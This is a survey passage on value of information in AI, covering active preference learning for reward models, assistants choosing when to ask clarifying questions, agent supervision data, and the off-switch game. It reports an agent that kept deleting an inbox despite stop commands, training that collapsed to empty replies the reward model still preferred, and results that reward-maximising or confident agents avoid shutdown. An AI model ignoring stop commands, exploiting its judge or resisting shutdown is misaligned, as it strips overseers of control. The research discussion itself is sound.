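Training several full-size reward models is often impractical, so researchers estimate uncertainty in ways that need less computation. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, use a single fixed language model to turn each prompt and reply into a list of numbers, then train an ensemble of small networks on those numbers. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, attach an ensemble of 100 small networks to one reward model, which adds well under 5% to its size. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network to imitate an ensemble, needs no extra networks, but Zhou and Biyik cite evidence that it represents uncertainty poorly.

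Asghari and colleagues send people the pair of replies for which the predicted choice probabilities vary most across their networks. One of their prompts asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The predictions varied least for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. They varied most for "positive" and "Neutral.", which are different answers, so a person's choice between them shows which is right.

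### The D-optimal criterion

Statisticians have long studied which measurements to take when each one is expensive. Their methods apply directly if the reward is linear, R = θ · φ. Here φ is the list of numbers that describes a prompt and reply, and θ is the list of weights the developer wants to learn. For a comparison q of two replies, let z be the difference between their lists and p the probability that people prefer the first. The *Fisher information* of the comparison is

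I(q) = p(1 − p) z zᵀ

This is a matrix, with a row and a column for each feature. A comparison is informative if the replies differ a lot and people's answer is hard to predict. The *D-optimal criterion* picks the batch Q with the highest

log det( Σ I(q) ), summed over the comparisons q in Q and any labelled earlier

The determinant, det, measures how much the labels reveal about all the weights together. The values of θ that remain plausible after labelling form an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to 1/√det, so the criterion minimises that volume.

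Suppose replies differ in only two features, detail and tone. Earlier labels provide 10 units of information about the weight of detail and 2 about the weight of tone. In type A comparisons, the replies differ by 4 in detail. In type B comparisons, they differ by 2 in tone. The model gives each reply a probability p = 0.5 of being preferred, so p(1 − p) is 0.25. Each type A comparison therefore adds 0.25 × 4² = 4 units about detail, and each type B comparison adds 0.25 × 2² = 1 unit about tone.

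| Batch | Information about detail | Information about tone | Determinant | Area of plausible values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 10 | 2 | 20 | 100% |
| Two of type A | 18 | 2 | 36 | 75% |
| Two of type B | 10 | 4 | 40 | 71% |
| One of each | 14 | 3 | 42 | 69% |

If the developer could buy only one label, B would be the better choice because it gives a determinant of 30, while the other comparison gives 28. A rule that scores each comparison separately would therefore fill the batch with copies of B, but a batch with one of each is better. If the model were already 95% sure of the answer to B, B would add only 0.19 units instead of 1.

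When the belief about θ is bell-shaped, maximising this determinant is the same as maximising information gain. Like information gain, the criterion can therefore use labels to estimate weights that hardly affect which replies the language model gives.

The formula also depends on p, which in turn depends on the unknown θ, so developers have to use their current estimate of θ. Liu and colleagues note that researchers haven't fully studied how well such approximations work for deep networks. Real models also have far more than two features. The list φ has 4,096 entries for a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, and each comparison measures only one combination of them, so the determinant stays at zero until there are at least 4,096 comparisons, unless the developer adds a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix.

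*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues that earlier methods based on D-optimality or the related G-optimality mainly offer worst-case guarantees. It proposes a design that concentrates on near-ties and proves a bound on the number of labels that depends on how hard the particular problem is.

### Choosing the prompts

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, choose both the prompt and the pair of replies. Their score, √(zᵀM⁻¹z), measures how uncertain the reward difference between the two replies still is, where M is the information matrix so far. In practice they leave the factor p(1 − p) out of the matrix to make it faster to update.

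They also prove that choosing prompts at random can fail. In their example, all prompts but one provide information about the same combination of features. The remaining prompt depends on a different combination, so if the random sample misses it, the model chooses the worse reply to that prompt. With 10,000 prompts and 500 labels, this happens with at least 90% probability, and the model loses about 9.2 points on that prompt. An active learner would ask a person to label it almost immediately.

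The proof concerns a method's loss on its worst prompt. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the loss in this example is less than 0.001 points, which few developers would notice unless the worst prompt was dangerous. Das and colleagues also prove that the worst-case loss of their own method shrinks as 1/√T with T labels. But that bound includes a factor that becomes enormous when some answers are nearly certain, so in this example it guarantees nothing useful until T is far larger than the number of prompts.

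### Avoiding redundant batches

Gleave and Irving earlier applied information gain to language models with an ensemble of full-size reward models, and found no benefit over random selection. Melo and colleagues attribute this partly to redundancy. A score designed for choosing one question at a time gives similar pairs similar scores, so the top of the ranking can contain many versions of the same question. The batch method of Das and colleagues can have the same problem, because it updates M only after the whole batch.

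Melo and colleagues add a second term to the score of each comparison:

score = information gain + w × entropy of the chosen prompts

The entropy is high when the prompts are spread out in the language model's internal representation, and w sets how much the entropy counts towards the score. The developer can estimate the entropy without any labels, from the distances between neighbouring prompts. After each pick, the method updates the entropy term but not the information gain. A second prompt about the same topic then scores lower, and the developer doesn't have to retrain anything until the batch is complete.

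### Active versions of direct preference optimisation

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats the change in a reply's probability as its reward:

implicit reward = β × log( probability under the current model / probability under the starting model )

Here β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. Training makes the replies people preferred more likely and the ones they rejected less likely.

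In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) select the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. These pairs have low Fisher information because the model is confident about the answer. But that confidence is often misplaced early in training, and DPO updates the model most on confident mistakes. If the implicit rewards differ by 3, a label that contradicts the model's prediction gets a weight of 0.95 in the update, and one that confirms it gets 0.05. The strategy works only if the model is confidently wrong often enough, and in their experiments it found many such cases.

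Kaixuan Ji and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach. As Melo and colleagues describe it, their method makes an optimistic estimate of the reward gap between replies and selects the pairs with the smallest gap. It also uses an uncertainty estimate to reduce the number of labels.

Other recent work changes which replies the language model writes. Zhang (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds a bonus for replies in regions that past labels leave highly uncertain, and reports better results than strong baselines with the same number of labels. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) studies similar methods based on optimism. Optimism can work here, unlike in active reinforcement learning, because people label the pairs the model writes, so trying an uncertain reply produces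 information.

### Choosing the comparison and the annotator together

If annotators differ in reliability, the best comparison depends on who will label it, and experts are more useful on close calls. Under the Boltzmann model, an annotator with rationality β provides β² × p(1 − p) × z zᵀ of information. When two replies are equally good, an annotator with β = 2 provides four times as much information as one with β = 1. When the replies differ by 4 points, the annotator with β = 2 almost never errs, so their label is predictable, and the annotator with β = 1 provides about 13 times as much information.

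Liu and colleagues describe a 2026 method that uses the D-optimal criterion to select conversations and annotators jointly. Many earlier methods gave each annotator one fixed level of expertise, but this one lets reliability vary with the type of conversation, since someone who judges code well may be a poor judge of medical advice.

### Do the savings hold up?

Reported savings range from none to a factor of ten or more. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the most sceptical test, which compared random selection with a method much like Muldrew and colleagues', using new replies generated repeatedly during DPO training.

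| Study | Source of the labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Melo and colleagues | People | 33% fewer labels than random selection on Reddit summaries, 68% fewer on news summaries |
| Das and colleagues | A sentiment classifier | More accurate reward model with 5% of the data than random selection with 40% |
| Muldrew and colleagues | GPT-4 | Win rates 1–6% higher on average than with random selection |
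| Asghari and colleagues | A simulated rater | Fewer than 20,000 labels match 200,000 used in offline training |
| Oh and colleagues | Reward models and GPT-5 models | No consistent improvement over random selection |

Only Melo and colleagues used labels from people. Their method chose pairs from existing datasets that people had already labelled, so each question it selected had a real answer. Such answers are noisy, and two annotators typically agree only 60–75% of the time. If each pair had one correct answer and people erred independently, each person would be right about 72–85% of the time. The savings refer to how well the reward model predicts people's choices. Better predictions don't always lead to better behaviour, as Zhou and Biyik found in simulated control tasks.

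The large saving reported by Das and colleagues comes from a simple task, in which a small GPT-2 model completes film reviews and positive sentiment is the only goal. They also tested a dialogue task, where their method's replies beat those of random selection 60% of the time. For that test, they built the training pool to include many hard comparisons. Pairs with nearly equal rewards made up 56% of the pool, compared with 43% of the original data. They acknowledge that this probably hurts random selection.

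Muldrew and colleagues repeated their tests with nine random seeds. On film reviews, their method won 82% of comparisons with the starting model after 256 labels, against 76% for random selection. After 768 labels, the gap was smaller, at 90% against 88%. On the harder task of summarising Reddit posts, their method beat human-written summaries 60% of the time after 512 labels, against 56% for random selection. The models for both tasks had about 800 million weights, and the tests used too few labels to show whether the lead would last over hundreds of thousands.

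Asghari and colleagues worked at a larger scale, with a language model of 9 billion weights and 200,000 training prompts. But their factor of ten comes from comparing two procedures that differ in more than the choice of questions. The offline baseline collects all its labels on replies from the starting model, while the new method updates the model after every 64 labels, so people compare steadily better replies. The researchers credit both online training and active selection with large gains, and the factor of ten includes both. A fairer baseline for active selection is their online version that picks two of the 16 replies at random.

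They also project that a million labels would match a billion used offline, a factor of 1,000. To get this figure, they extended a curve fitted to offline training to 5,000 times the largest number of labels they had tested. The simulated rater was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback, and it answered according to the Bradley–Terry formula. The same rater judged the final models, so learning its mistakes would have counted as success.

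Oh and colleagues tested models with up to 7 billion weights. GPT-5 models labelled and judged the largest model's replies. After training with random selection, that model won 53–58% of comparisons with its starting version, compared with 49–52% after active selection. Oh and colleagues suggest that a well-trained model's replies are already varied and informative enough for a random sample to work well. Active selection also increased the time for each cycle of selection and training from 9 seconds to about 181.

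Model size alone probably doesn't explain why these results differ from those of Asghari and colleagues, whose model was only slightly larger. How uncertainty is estimated may matter more. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, based on differences in implicit reward, whereas Asghari and colleagues measured disagreement within an ensemble. The DeepMind researchers also tried training without a separate reward model and found that it wasn't competitive.

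Active selection sometimes prevented training from collapsing, but not reliably. With a small Gemma model and a safety-focused reward model as the judge, random selection lowered accuracy on standard tests by an average of 9.6 percentage points, while active selection left it unchanged. Results varied widely across the three random seeds, some of which collapsed. In one test on following instructions, however, training collapsed with active selection and the score fell by 9.4 points, while random selection raised it by 1.1.

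### When a model supplies the labels

Active selection saves less money when a model, rather than people, labels the comparisons. Suppose it reduces the number of labels needed from 30,000 to 20,000. If people charge $1 per label, that saves $10,000. If a model's labels cost a tenth of a cent each, it saves $10, which may not cover the extra computing that active selection requires. The developer may then do better to label more randomly chosen pairs.

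Additional labels help only if the model providing them is reliable. Muldrew and colleagues had two models label the same 50 pairs twice. GPT-4 gave the same answer more than 90% of the time, but GPT-3.5 did so only about 60% of the time, barely better than chance. Repeating the question can average out this inconsistency, but it can't correct labels that consistently favor the wrong replies.

In an extreme case reported by Oh and colleagues, a Gemma model's replies shrank during training from an average of 206 characters until, by step 500, all 16 sampled replies were empty. The reward model still rated the empty replies above the starting model's replies more than 70% of the time. Selecting comparisons that teach the judge's preferences more efficiently would only speed up this kind of failure.

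A developer could instead let a model label most pairs and ask people only about those where the model's judgement is doubtful and a mistake would matter. Deciding which pairs to send to people is again a question of value of information, with two sources of answers at different prices. None of the experiments in the table tested combining the two.

### A budget counted in labels

These methods usually set the question cost c from the joint problem to zero and limit the number of questions to k. They choose questions for a training run, and the people who answer are usually not the model's eventual users. Their labels can improve the model's general behaviour, but can't show what a particular user wants in a given conversation.

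Developers use uncertainty instead of value of information to rank the 1.2 million candidate pairs. Because the action rule is the training run, ranking them by value of information would take 2.4 million training runs, two per pair.

Counting labels also gives every comparison the same weight, however long it takes to judge. Two long answers to a medical question take far longer to compare than two one-word replies, and answers of similar quality may take longer than pairs with an obvious winner. If the selected pairs take people one and a half times as long to judge, a method that needs 33% fewer labels saves no working time. Dividing each pair's score by its expected labelling time would correct for this, but the developer would first have to measure how long people take.

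A fixed budget also gives a developer no reason to stop labeling early. When Muldrew and colleagues selected Reddit posts at random, doubling the number of labels from 256 to 512 raised the win rate only from 55% to 56%. If each label had a price, a developer could judge whether one percentage point was worth buying 256 more.

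## Assistants that decide whether to ask or act

Labelled comparisons can't supply what a particular request leaves out. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. The user may mean the 1947 film, with Edmund Gwenn, or the 1994 remake, with Richard Attenborough. The assistant can pick one, mention both, or ask which film the user means.

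Here θ is the user's intent, written as a sentence such as "the user means the remake". Questions and answers are free text, so nobody can list every possible intent or write down a formula for how people reply. Recent methods use a language model to suggest possible intents and predict replies.

### Simulating the conversation first

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues treat the conversation as an assistance game. Their method, REVOIR, needs no training. One language model plays every part, with a different prompt for each. When REVOIR answers questions, it does the following at each turn:

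1. It proposes five hypotheses about what the user means.
2. It scores each hypothesis from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, then scales the scores to add up to one. These weights are its belief.
3. It drafts an answer to the request, scores the draft against each hypothesis, and averages the scores using the weights. Subtracting any costs gives the value of acting.
4. It proposes five clarifying questions. For each one, it imagines the reply that a user with each intent would give, updates the belief, drafts a new answer and scores it. The weighted average, minus the costs of the question and the reply, is the value of asking.
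5. It asks the best question if asking has a higher value than acting. Otherwise it sends the draft.

The comparison in the last step uses

V(ask) = E[ V(act) after the reply − cost of the reply ] − cost of the question

A language model already assigns a probability to any text, so the researchers could have used those probabilities as the weights. They asked for scores instead because the probabilities also depend on irrelevant features such as typos and text length.

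The user sets the costs by stating how many words they are willing to read and write per message. A message within this budget costs 0. Above it, the cost rises linearly and reaches 1 at twice the budget. With a budget of 50 words, a 60-word reply costs 0.2.

In the film example, suppose the assistant gives the 1947 film a weight of 0.6 and the remake 0.4. The right actor scores 1, the wrong one scores 0, and asking a question and getting a reply subtracts 0.1 from the score. Naming Gwenn at once has an expected score of 0.6. Asking first has an expected score of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the assistant should ask.

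### When the user can correct a mistake

That calculation assumes that the first answer ends the conversation. In most chats, the user can reply "No, I meant the remake." If writing the correction also costs 0.1, answering at once is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.96, more than the 0.9 from asking. The user spends effort on a question every time, but on a correction only when the guess is wrong. REVOIR therefore adds a second term to the value of acting:

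V(act) = score of the draft + P(correction) × (expected score of the next attempt − cost of the correction)

This reasoning assumes that the user notices the mistake. If users catch a fraction m of wrong answers, answering at once is worth 0.6 + 0.36m, which is below 0.9 unless they catch at least 83%. A user who means the remake but doesn't know its cast may believe the answer "Edmund Gwenn".

The correction must also come before the mistake does any harm. If a wrong action loses a further d points, acting at once is worth 0.96 − 0.4d, so the assistant should ask whenever d is more than 0.15. d is close to zero for a wrong name in a chat, but it can be large for an email sent to the wrong client, because the email can't be unsent.

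Some agents give users little chance to intervene. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 deployed agents and found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of them. With five of the 30, users can't easily intervene between sending a request and receiving the result. Stop commands may also fail. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists an OpenClaw agent that began deleting a Gmail inbox and continued despite repeated commands to stop. An assistant therefore shouldn't count on being corrected after it starts to act, because it may not receive or obey the correction.

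REVOIR can also overestimate the value of acting, because it estimates the probability of a correction as one minus the largest weight, regardless of what the draft says. In the example this gives 0.4, which is right for a draft that names only Gwenn. A draft that names both actors needs no correction, but if it gets full marks, the formula still adds 0.36, for a total of 1.36 when the maximum is 1.

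### What REVOIR achieved

The first test used CondAmbigQA, a dataset of 2,000 ambiguous questions. GPT-4o-mini played the user and also scored the final answers from 0 to 1. The table shows results for a small assistant, Llama-3.1-8B, at the smallest and largest word budgets the researchers tried. Another version of REVOIR chooses questions by information gain about the user's intent.

| Method | Questions, if the first answer is final | Score | Questions + corrections, if the user can correct | Score |
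|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, smallest budget | 1.9 | 0.537 | 1.0 + 1.3 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, largest budget | 5.6 | 0.553 | 2.6 + 1.3 | 0.562 |
| Information gain, smallest budget | 2.0 | 0.526 | 2.2 + 1.4 | 0.560 |
| Information gain, largest budget | 9.1 | 0.536 | 8.5 + 1.7 | 0.556 |
| Prompted to reason and decide for itself | 3.8 | 0.541 | 4.5 + 0.6 | 0.568 |
| Answers directly | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |

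REVOIR asked about half as many questions when the user could correct it. The total number of questions and corrections fell at six of the seven budgets, but rose from 1.9 to 2.2 at the smallest. With the information-gain version, the total rose at every budget.

The scores differ little. A model that received the correct answer and rephrased it scored only 0.619, so clarification could add about 0.12 to a direct answer. REVOIR gained just under half of that when its first answer was final. When the user could correct mistakes, the prompted model scored slightly higher than REVOIR but took more of the user's time.

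The researchers also varied how much the prompted assistant reasoned before each step, using a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers didn't improve steadily. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that it used the extra reasoning to try to write a better answer instead of considering whether to ask.

When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was allowed to reason for longer, its direct answers scored higher than every method that asked questions, because they covered several meanings of a question at once. For the film question, it listed actors from four or five productions. The scoring doesn't penalise length, so the test can't show whether a user would rather answer one short question or read the whole list.

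In the second test, ADAPT, the assistant does cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen with more than 230 objects. Each user has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first, and the score is the share of these preferences that the result satisfies. The familiar users in the table are those whose preferences were in the fine-tuned models' training data. The prompt for one version of REVOIR included the same preferences as examples.

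| Method | Familiar users | New users | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with STaR-GATE | 34% | 34% | 2 |
| Fine-tuned with Reflection-DPO | 44% | 43% | 10 |
| Always asks | 52% | 51% | 22 |
| REVOIR without examples | 52% | 50% | About 2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 59% | 56% | About 2 |
| Told every preference | 66% | 66% | 0 |

REVOIR beat the better fine-tuned policy by 13 to 15 percentage points with about a fifth as many questions. The examples account for roughly half of that lead. REVOIR also had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, whereas the fine-tuned models could ask at any point.

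REVOIR may have stopped asking too soon. The researchers set the cost of a question at 0.0005, or a twentieth of a percentage point of satisfaction. REVOIR stopped after about two questions, which implies that it valued a third at less than that. Yet a model that knew every preference did 7 to 10 points better. Part of the reason may be that REVOIR looks only one question ahead. A language model's scores may also be too coarse to register small gains.

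### Stakes, prices and shaky probabilities

Dong, Hu and colleagues had published a similar rule in *Value of Information* in January 2026. The assistant estimates each question's value of information and subtracts the question's cost. It asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if none is positive. It asks only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, so the language model can work through every possible answer.

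A common alternative is to ask until the assistant's confidence passes a fixed threshold, but this ignores how much a correct guess is worth. Suppose a question costs 0.05 points and raises the chance of a correct guess from 80% to 84%. If a correct guess is worth 1 point, asking adds 0.04 points on average, which is less than the question costs. If a correct guess is worth 10 points, asking adds 0.4 points and is worthwhile. Dong and colleagues used these two rewards in a version of Twenty Questions, with 1 point for identifying one of 100 animals and 10 points for identifying one of 15 diseases from a patient's description. Their other two tasks were predicting which of three flights a traveller would choose and shopping online from a request with details removed.

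They compared their rule with thresholds, fixed numbers of questions and other simple strategies, across two language models and a range of costs. The rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The table shows the combined results for animals and diseases with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Cost per question | Best alternative | Utility of the alternative | Utility of the rule | Difference |
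|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Confidence threshold | 8.30 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | Confidence threshold | 6.88 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | Five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | Confidence threshold | 2.28 | 1.38 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | No questions | 0 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

The researchers tuned the alternatives separately at each cost, while their own rule needed no tuning. The rule's largest lead was 1.36 points, at a cost of 0.05. It did worse than the best alternative at the two highest costs.

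Unless the result in the last row is due to chance, the rule must have overestimated what its questions would achieve. An assistant that valued questions correctly would never do worse on average than one that never asks, because it could always choose not to ask.

One possible cause is the way the language model updates its belief. Under Bayes' rule, the beliefs after each possible answer, weighted by how likely the answers are, must average to the belief before the question. Dong and colleagues instead prompt the language model with an imagined answer and have it state its probabilities again, and these may not average to the original ones. Suppose the model's probability for a diagnosis is 70% and rises to 80% whatever the answer, because a longer conversation looks more conclusive. The question is worthless, but with 10 points at stake the rule gives it a value of 1 point. REVOIR can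 make the same error, since it also has a language model rescore its hypotheses after each imagined reply.

Dong and colleagues checked how often the model's top guess was right at each level of stated confidence. The probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases, where mistakes matter most. This check covers the model's current beliefs, but the value of a question also depends on how the answer would change them.

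### Training a model to ask

These calculations take a lot of computing. Even at the smallest budget, REVOIR processed about 10,600 tokens (pieces of text) per conversation with Llama-3.1-8B, four times as many as the prompted model did. A model trained to recognise when a question is worthwhile can decide without simulating anything.

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models to answer questions about financial tables. In one example, a user asks for an operating loss carryforward, and the table lists one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. The researchers first had the models imitate good clarifying conversations, but after this stage the models never asked clarifying questions. Their method, CIGAsk, then used reinforcement learning with two rewards besides the usual one for a correct answer.

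One of them measures how much the user's reply helped:

log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it)

The probabilities come from a frozen copy of the model. If a reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 80%, its log probability rises by 1.39, and training adds 0.3 times that to the reward. A vague question such as "Could you provide more context?" received little reward because the simulated user only repeated the request. When the model asked which period the user meant, the simulated user supplied the missing year. When Li and colleagues computed this reward with the model being trained instead of the frozen copy, the final model answered far less accurately.

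The other reward depends on whether the request really was ambiguous, according to labels in the dataset.

| Request | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

This table sets a threshold for asking. If a request is ambiguous with probability p, asking earns 0.6p − 0.3 on average and not asking earns −0.3p, so asking is better when p exceeds one third. If the model also earned 0.3 for not asking when a request is clear, the threshold would be one half.

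After training, the larger model, with 7 billion weights, asked a clarifying question about 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones. Its answers scored 0.795 for word overlap with the correct answer, up from 0.581 before reinforcement learning. When trained without the reward based on ambiguity, it asked questions about only 17% of ambiguous requests, and it more often made up the user's reply instead of waiting for one. When trained without the reward for helpful replies, it still asked questions about 76% of ambiguous requests, but its answers after a question were less accurate.

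Only about 16% of requests in the dataset are ambiguous, so with an error rate of 26% on clear requests, around 61% of the model's questions would be unnecessary. Whether that is too many depends on how much a question bothers the user. REVOIR's user can change the penalty for asking in the settings, but CIGAsk's designers fix it during training.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had less success with a related approach. They fine-tuned a model partly on questions that raised the probability of the correct answer. It scored about 0.45 on CondAmbigQA, while a model that answered directly scored 0.495. They suspect that making one reference answer more probable doesn't necessarily improve open-ended answers. Li and colleagues scored answers by their overlap with the reference, a measure much closer to what they had rewarded. Their results come from a single training run, and GPT-4o, which knew the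 true intent, played the user.

### When an answer comes too late

The dinner-party robot did better by waiting to ask until it saw a wine glass. An agent that writes code or prepares a report may have to redo its work if it waits. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, describe an agent that spends 30 actions building a quarterly table before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters. They put an upper limit on the value of an answer that arrives at time t:

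value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of actions so far that relied on the missing information)

To measure the effect of timing, the researchers removed one piece of information from each task, stopped the agent from asking questions, and supplied the missing piece at a set point. They did more than 6,000 runs across 84 such tasks with four language models. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded when the agent lacked either the goal or an input, such as which data source to use. The percentages show how far the agent had got when it received the missing piece, relative to the usual length of a run with full instructions.

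| Task and missing information | Never told | Told at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Told at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Using software tools, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Repairing code, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Repairing code, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

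In the tool tasks, learning the goal 10% of the way through was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30%. The benefit of receiving a missing input fell more slowly, perhaps because agents could sometimes find the data themselves.

According to the paper's abstract, clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. The results fit this claim on tool tasks with a missing input, where success fell from 0.33 with no clarification to 0.25 when the information came 90% of the way through. But this result covers only 28 pairings of a task and a model, so the drop amounts to about two of them. In code repair, even an answer that late was better than none. Timing had little effect in a third set of tasks, simulated office work, partly because the agents usually failed even with full instructions.

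Gulati and colleagues then let three models decide for themselves whether to ask, in 100 sessions each of office work with something missing.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question | Sessions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | – |

Every task lacked some information, so asking in about half the sessions isn't obviously too much, though Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier" for it. Some of the gaps were harmless, which makes the ideal rate hard to determine. A clearer problem is that agents that asked for the goal typically did so near the midpoint, when an answer helped little in the tool tasks. Claude succeeded more often with fewer questions, but the models differ in too many other ways for this to show that its questions were better.

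### Simulated users and invented prices

All these tests used programs to simulate the user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made the most direct comparison with people. Nine annotators read finished conversations and a note on what the user had meant, then judged whether the last answer was satisfactory. Their judgments matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 conversations.

People would have accepted ten of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. Six of those ten looked fine but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant, and people missed the conflict even with the intended meaning written in front of them. If real users also miss such mistakes, an assistant that acts first and waits for a correction will leave more errors in place than the simulations suggest.

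Simulated users are also unusually attentive. In another test, the simulated user brushed off a fifth of the questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR kept its advantage when its first answer was final. Its model of the user didn't include such replies, so the test also shows that the method tolerates some error in that model. The replies came at random, though, and real people may be more likely to give them when they are tired of questions.

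The researchers chose the costs themselves, and their choice can determine which method performs best. Dong and colleagues' rule beat every alternative when a question cost 0.05 but lost when it cost 0.10. None of these experiments measured how much questions bother people. Dong and colleagues give every question the same cost, even if it is the fifth interruption in a row. They regard this as a first approximation and suggest refining it by studying real users.

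### Assistants in everyday use

Evidence from real users is only starting to appear. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and with its other models through its programming interface. AI Agent Economy's blog post about the study, *Claude Code Auto Mode*, gives as its headline finding that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupt it. That ratio may apply only to complex tasks.

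People also change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users let Claude Code work for long periods without approving each step, but interrupt it more often during complex tasks. They seem to move from answering questions in advance to correcting mistakes as they happen, which suits an agent whose work is easy to watch and undo.

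Anthropic's staff intervened less over time. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the company's text, reports an average of 5.4 interventions per session in August and 3.3 in December. Over the same period, the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. This makes it more likely that staff intervened less because the agent's work had improved than because they had stopped checking it. Anthropic's staff know the tool unusually well, so other users may see a different trend.

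Some interruptions have little to do with missing information. In one session from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of coding sessions with real users, a user asked for a change to a README file and the agent began running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the original request word for word. The request was already clear, so a better rule for asking questions might not have prevented the mistake. In another session, the agent paused to offer the user a choice of workflows.

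A person who runs several agents also has to sort the agents' questions. Wang and colleagues cite an internal Anthropic study in which employees built tools to triage competing requests from their agents. They also cite usage data from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that shows people running several agents at once in separate threads.

Counts of questions and interruptions don't measure whether an agent asked the right questions. An agent that asks twice as often as people interrupt it may be preventing serious mistakes or wasting its users' time. To find out which, a laboratory could let its agent skip a random sample of low-risk questions and compare the results with those from cases where it asked, including how often users later had to correct the work.

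## What the value of an answer secures for alignment

In the methods described so far, an answer is worth whatever it adds to the agent's reward. Some researchers hope that this value can also help keep a powerful agent under human control. An agent that gains from people's judgement has a reason to consult them, and a person who tries to switch it off also gives it information.

The hope responds to the worry that an agent pursuing its reward would resist being turned off. Turner proved that, under fairly broad conditions, most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues defined a *corrigible* system as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention" despite the usual incentives to resist, as quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020).

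### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, work out when a robot would leave its off switch alone. The robot is considering one action, whose value to the person, U, it doesn't know. It has three options:

- bypass the person and act at once, which yields U
- announce the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it, which yields U, or switch the robot off, which yields 0
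- switch itself off, which yields 0

Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows an action of value U. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

This is the value of information again: the expected payoff when the person decides, minus the payoff of the robot's best choice without her.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once yields 7 − 3 = 4 on average. If the person always judges correctly, she allows the action only when it is good, so waiting yields 7 on average and the incentive to wait is 7 − 4 = 3. With a perfect judge, the incentive can never be negative, because she stops the robot only when stopping is better. Even a robot that is 99% sure the action is good gains 0.1 on average by waiting.

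The argument depends on the person's decision carrying information about U. If the person pressed the switch at random, waiting would yield a mixture of U and 0, which is never worth more than the better of acting and stopping.

If the person errs with probability e, she allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Waiting yields 7(1 − e) − 3e = 7 − 10e, so the incentive to wait disappears at e = 0.3, which is also how often the robot would be wrong if it acted on its own. When the possible gain and loss are equal, a robot inclined to act waits only for a person who errs less often than it does. The table shows a person who errs 5% of the time.

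| Robot's probability that the action is good | Best payoff without the person | Payoff from waiting | Incentive to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.70 | 4 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.90 | 8 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.4 | −0.4 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think the last row is always a defect. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch, because the car can determine what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

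They also derive the incentive for a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

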